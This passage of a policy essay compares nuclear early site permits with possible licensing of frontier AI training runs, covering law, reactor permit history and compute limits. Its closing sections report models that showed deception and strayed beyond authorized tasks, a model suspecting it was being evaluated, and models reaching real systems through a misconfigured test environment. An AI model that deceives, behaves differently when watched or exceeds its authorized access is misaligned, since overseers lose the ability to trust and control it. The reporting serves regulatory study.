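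Courts allow some licensing of this kind if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, judicial review is available, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. In reactor licensing, by contrast, the applicant must show that its site is suitable. Mark and Scher note that rules that do not target the content of speech may not need these safeguards. They also treat computer hardware as outside the First Amendment, so a license confined to the physical data center should face less First Amendment risk than one covering a model's release.

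A regulator would also lack the authority to adapt the NRC's rules to AI on its own. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license frontier models in general and that Congress would have to pass a law. The bills now before Congress could grant that authority.

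Even with a statute, writing the rules would take time. White House review of a major rule can take 90 days before the proposed rule is published and another 90 before the final version, with a public comment period of 30 to 60 days in between, or up to 180 for a complex rule. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies or people requires another approval, which Mark and Scher say can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure. Khan sees a drawback in such exemptions, because public consultation makes it harder for the regulated companies to shape the rules privately and gives them some warning of changes.

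The most important legal question about a permit with finality is what the holder gains when the regulator grants it. The Constitution's guarantee of due process protects a benefit if the holder has "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor with a one-year contract had no such claim to a second year, because the contract promised only one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether an uninsured driver might be liable for an accident before suspending the driver's license. An AI developer could similarly be entitled to a hearing before it lost a license.

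Staged approval would create such claims earlier than a single license at release would. Finality would make them stronger, because it is meant to let the holder rely on the decision. Suppose a regulator certifies a data center's security for 15 years, and in the third year researchers discover a new way to steal weights. The regulator could demand better protection before the next training run if the certificate did not limit future reviews, but if the certificate were final, the regulator would first have to show that the new threat fell within one of the listed exceptions. The owner could contest that in a hearing.

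Congress could limit the problem when writing the law. Mark and Scher advise it to state exactly when an entitlement begins and to let licenses lapse unless the holder renews them, because a license with no expiration date gives its holder an open-ended claim. The NRC's July 2026 proposal to remove expiration dates from site permits would therefore be a poor model. The law could also settle some features of a data center, such as its location and construction, while allowing new security requirements. The government can sometimes act before a hearing in an emergency, as it does when it seizes diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for an imminently dangerous model.

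It is unclear whether the government would owe compensation to a developer that had invested heavily before regulators restricted its model. A developer with a final permit would probably have a better claim than one without, because the government would have encouraged it to rely on the permit when investing.

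## What the reactor record and AI training show

Early approval is worth copying for AI if site permits made reactors easier to build, and if an AI developer can describe the limits of a training run well before it begins. The evidence on reactors covers more than twenty years of permits. The evidence on training runs is newer, and much of it comes from the developers.

### Six permits and two reactors

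Companies first applied for early site permits in 2003, fourteen years after the NRC created them. The agency has issued six. The table draws on NRC records and the Department of Energy's *Quarterly Nuclear Deployment Scorecard* (2016).

| Site | Applied | Issued | Years taken | New reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Illinois | September 2003 | March 2007 | 3.5 | None |
| Grand Gulf, Mississippi | October 2003 | April 2007 | 3.5 | None |
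| North Anna, Virginia | September 2003 | November 2007 | 4.2 | None, despite a combined license in June 2017 |
| Vogtle, Georgia | August 2006 | August 2009 | 3.0 | Two, in service since 2023 and 2024 |
| PSEG, New Jersey | May 2010 | May 2016 | 5.9 | None |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | May 2016 | December 2019 | 3.6 | None yet; construction permit in September 2026 |

Exelon also applied for a site in Victoria County, Texas, but withdrew in October 2012, according to the Department of Energy (2021).

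The average permit took about four years. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) summarizes costs across the six reviews without listing them by site. The reviews took between 14,626 and 64,940 staff hours, with an average of 29,104, plus an average of $2.76 million for contractors. At the agency's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average review comes to about $12 million, including contractors but not the applicant's own surveys and paperwork.

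Six permits led to only two working reactors, a poor result if the aim was to get plants built, but the market explains much of it. Cheap natural gas made even existing reactors hard to run at a profit, and the Department of Energy linked the closure of Vermont Yankee in 2014 to sustained low gas prices. Companies without site permits didn't build either. NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists eight new reactors with combined licenses, three at Vogtle and North Anna, which had early site permits, and five at Fermi, Lee and Turkey Point, which did not. Only the two at Vogtle are running. The other license holders already had full permission to build, so a site permit could not have solved the problem that stopped them.

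### Vogtle

Vogtle is the permit's one clear success, but it is a weak test of the idea. Southern Nuclear had already chosen its reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, when it applied for the site permit. The other five applicants had not chosen one and used a plant parameter envelope. Southern also applied for a combined license in March 2008, seventeen months before the NRC approved the site.

The owners of the Summer plant in South Carolina applied for a combined license in the same month as Southern, for the same design, but without an early site permit. The NRC licensed Vogtle on February 10, 2012, and Summer seven weeks later. Both plants had to wait until the agency approved a revised AP1000 design in December 2011, so questions about the site probably did not hold up either license. Summer's owners abandoned construction in 2017.

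The environmental findings for Vogtle survived a challenge after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, when opponents argued that the NRC had to reconsider them. The Commission refused. Klein (2025), in *NEI Guidance for Implementing the Requirements of 10 CFR Part 52*, quotes the test it applied, that new information must "paint a seriously different picture of the environmental landscape". A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. The NRC could still impose new safety requirements, and it ordered Vogtle, like other plants, to prepare for accidents more severe than it was designed to handle.

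The project still ran late and over budget. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) attributes part of the delay to significant design changes that became necessary during construction. A site permit doesn't cover the design. The National Academies also warn that a design certification or combined license tends to freeze a design too early, so that later corrections need the regulator's approval and take time and money. Early approval suits a site better than a design because developers don't expect to change the site's bedrock.

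### Clinch River

TVA used the permit as the NRC had intended, getting a site approved first and choosing a reactor later. According to Hicks (2020), in *Summary Overview of Content Guidance for Early Site Permit Applications*, the NRC took more than seven months just to accept the application for review, its staff finished the safety review in June 2019, and the NRC issued the permit that December. The permit covered two or more small reactors producing up to 800 megawatts of heat each and 2,420 megawatts in all.

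In May 2025 TVA applied to build one reactor there, a BWRX-300, which produces 870 megawatts of heat. The reactor did not fit the envelope, so TVA had to ask for eleven variances. Its application document, *Clinch River Nuclear Site Exemptions and Variances*, gives the reasons. Seven came from the choice of reactor and covered the extra heat, a ground level 6.5 feet lower than planned, a new groundwater model to suit the layout, and four kinds of radioactive release. Three more replaced old data or software, including the 2010 census. The last, a revised groundwater level, reflected both the new software and the new layout.

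The NRC's staff accepted them all. The NRC's *Site Characteristics and Site Parameters* explains that 870 megawatts was acceptable because it was well within the total for the site. Releases of several radioactive substances were higher than the permit had assumed, because nobody had considered this design when setting the envelope, but the resulting doses stayed within legal limits. Most of the other values still applied. The NRC did not reopen the comparison with alternative sites when it prepared its new environmental statement.

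So the main decision, that the site was suitable for reactors, stood, but the envelope needed correcting. *Report on Lessons Learned from the NP 2010 Early Site Permit Program*, which reviewed the first three permits, had already called the envelope "a major source of confusion" between applicants and the NRC.

The time the permit saved is harder to determine. The NRC finished the construction review in 14 months, four months early, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026) reports that the staff cut its estimate of the work from 25,000 hours to about 16,500, and credited efficient reviewing and frequent contact with TVA. The NRC took 18 months to review four gas-cooled reactors at a Texas chemical plant that had no early site permit,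 according to Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026). But the agency had not permitted a gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, so the unfamiliar design alone could account for the four-month difference. TVA had also spent more than three and a half years getting the site permit.

TVA has announced no construction date and is still negotiating over who will share the cost. Some safety questions also remain for the operating license. Even in a mature industry, regulators leave some questions until they can test the machine. In this case, the NRC's advisory committee wants tests on the finished reactor to confirm that its cooling water circulates stably at startup and at low power.

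### Renewals and the 2026 rules

The first permits expire in 2027, and their holders have had to decide how much the settled findings are worth to them. In June 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute sent the NRC proposed guidance on renewals, which Klein introduced. The ordinary route in the guidance would let holders rely on existing public data and update only what had materially changed. An alternative, which needs an exemption from the regulations, would let them postpone the whole update. The institute argues that holders would otherwise pay to update their data twice, once to renew the permit and again when they applied to build.

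The NRC staff agreed with the general approach and with a trial of the alternative, and Grand Gulf became that trial. Its owner applied in September 2025 to renew the permit for another 20 years without updating the site information. According to NRC's *System Energy Resources Inc.; Grand Gulf Early Site Permit* (2026), the agency accepted the application for review on the condition that the renewed permit would carry no finality on site safety, the environment or the other matters a permit normally settles. The owner could restore finality later by submitting current information, which opponents could then challenge at a hearing. The NRC had not endorsed the guidance as of that January notice.

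The owner is therefore willing to give up finality for now to avoid the cost of keeping the findings current. Dominion, by contrast, filed its own request for North Anna in July 2026. World Nuclear News' *Dominion keeps options open for North Anna new build* describes the request as a way to preserve the permit beyond November 2027.

In April 2026 the NRC adopted an optional rule that gives applicants, including those seeking early site permits, another way to settle questions early. Its generic environmental impact statement sets values for reactors and sites in general. An applicant whose project falls within the values for an issue can rely on the agency's existing finding on that issue. This extends the envelope approach from one site to the whole country. The NRC (2026) estimated that the rule would save up to $37.7 million over 45 applications, or roughly $840,000 each, and plans to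 review the findings every ten years.

Part 53, the NRC's new licensing route for reactors of any technology, also includes the early site permit. Klein describes the permit provisions in the 2024 proposal for Part 53 as equivalent to those in Part 52. The NRC evidently still considers the permit useful, although it has changed much else about licensing.

### Can a training run be bounded in advance?

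A reactor site changes slowly. The NRC expects the population within ten miles of Clinch River to grow from 98,127 in 2020 to 119,055 in 2070, a rise of 21 percent. Earthquake risk changes even more slowly, although estimates of it can change faster than the risk itself. *Report on Lessons Learned from the NP 2010 Early Site Permit Program* notes that the NRC and the industry spent considerable time deciding how to use new seismic methods.

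The obvious quantity to limit in a training run is the amount of computation, which a regulator could check fairly well. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In thirty days it could perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 10<sup>26</sup> if the chips averaged 40 percent of full speed. The owner could not exceed the higher figure in that time, just as a power company could not get 870 megawatts from an 800-megawatt reactor.

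Engineers can convert a reactor's extra heat into an estimated radiation dose, and the conversion will be much the same in ten years. The amount of computation used to train an AI model is harder to interpret, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

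At that rate, a training run under a fixed limit on computation could achieve after two years what would have taken 36 (6 × 6) times as much computation at the start. After ten years, the shortest term of an early site permit, the multiple would be 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million. Nobody knows whether the rate will last, and such a run would not necessarily be 60 million times as dangerous. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the multiple after ten years would still be about 1,000.

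A regulator could write a falling limit into the permit. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years to keep allowing the same capability. The holder would know the schedule from the start, so the permit could still provide finality. But the regulator would be committing itself to a guess about future research, and the limit would soon affect much smaller projects.

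Thresholds set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations already miss important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Under Salvador's scheme, those models would have escaped the full process unless the regulator had used its power to bring in smaller projects. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high, so a regulator would need the company's own records. But he called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it may still help a regulator decide which companies to watch, even when it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

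Developers can predict some results of training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described forecasting the model's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Such forecasts could support the capability estimates Salvador wants. But OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict, and a regulator would care more about a model's skill at hacking than its average error on text.

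### What appears only after training

A model's behavior is even harder to forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI may have seen warning signs during training, but it still planned a release. A regulator that had approved the training run beforehand, with less information than OpenAI, would probably not have predicted the result.

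The case also supports deciding late, since the tests stopped a release. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI was still able to release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Tests on a finished model have their own limits, because a model may behave better in a suspected test than in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though this did not necessarily change its behavior. Geologists don't face this problem, because measuring a fault line doesn't change it. For AI, even a good result from the last stage before release is weaker evidence than a site survey, and a regulator would have more reason to keep the matter open.

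### What a regulator could settle early

A data center is much more like a reactor site. Its location, walls, entry controls and the separation of its power and cooling systems from public areas are likely to change little over ten years. A regulator that certified the building in advance, as Salvador suggests, could also record its maximum computing capacity and require the owner to apply for a variance before adding chips. The regulator would then know how much computation could take place there, though not what the resulting models could do.

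Guards and locked rooms may protect model weights adequately for years, but defenses against hackers depend on software and on what attackers have learned. At Clinch River, TVA kept the basic finding that the site was suitable but had to update its survey of nearby hazards. The new survey identified industrial facilities, roads and two gas pipelines that needed further review. A data center's owner could likewise keep its approval for the building and submit new evidence on cybersecurity before each large training run.

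Inspectors would need to check the isolation of test systems more often than that. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models reached real systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. An inspector could have found nothing wrong with the building and approved it years earlier.
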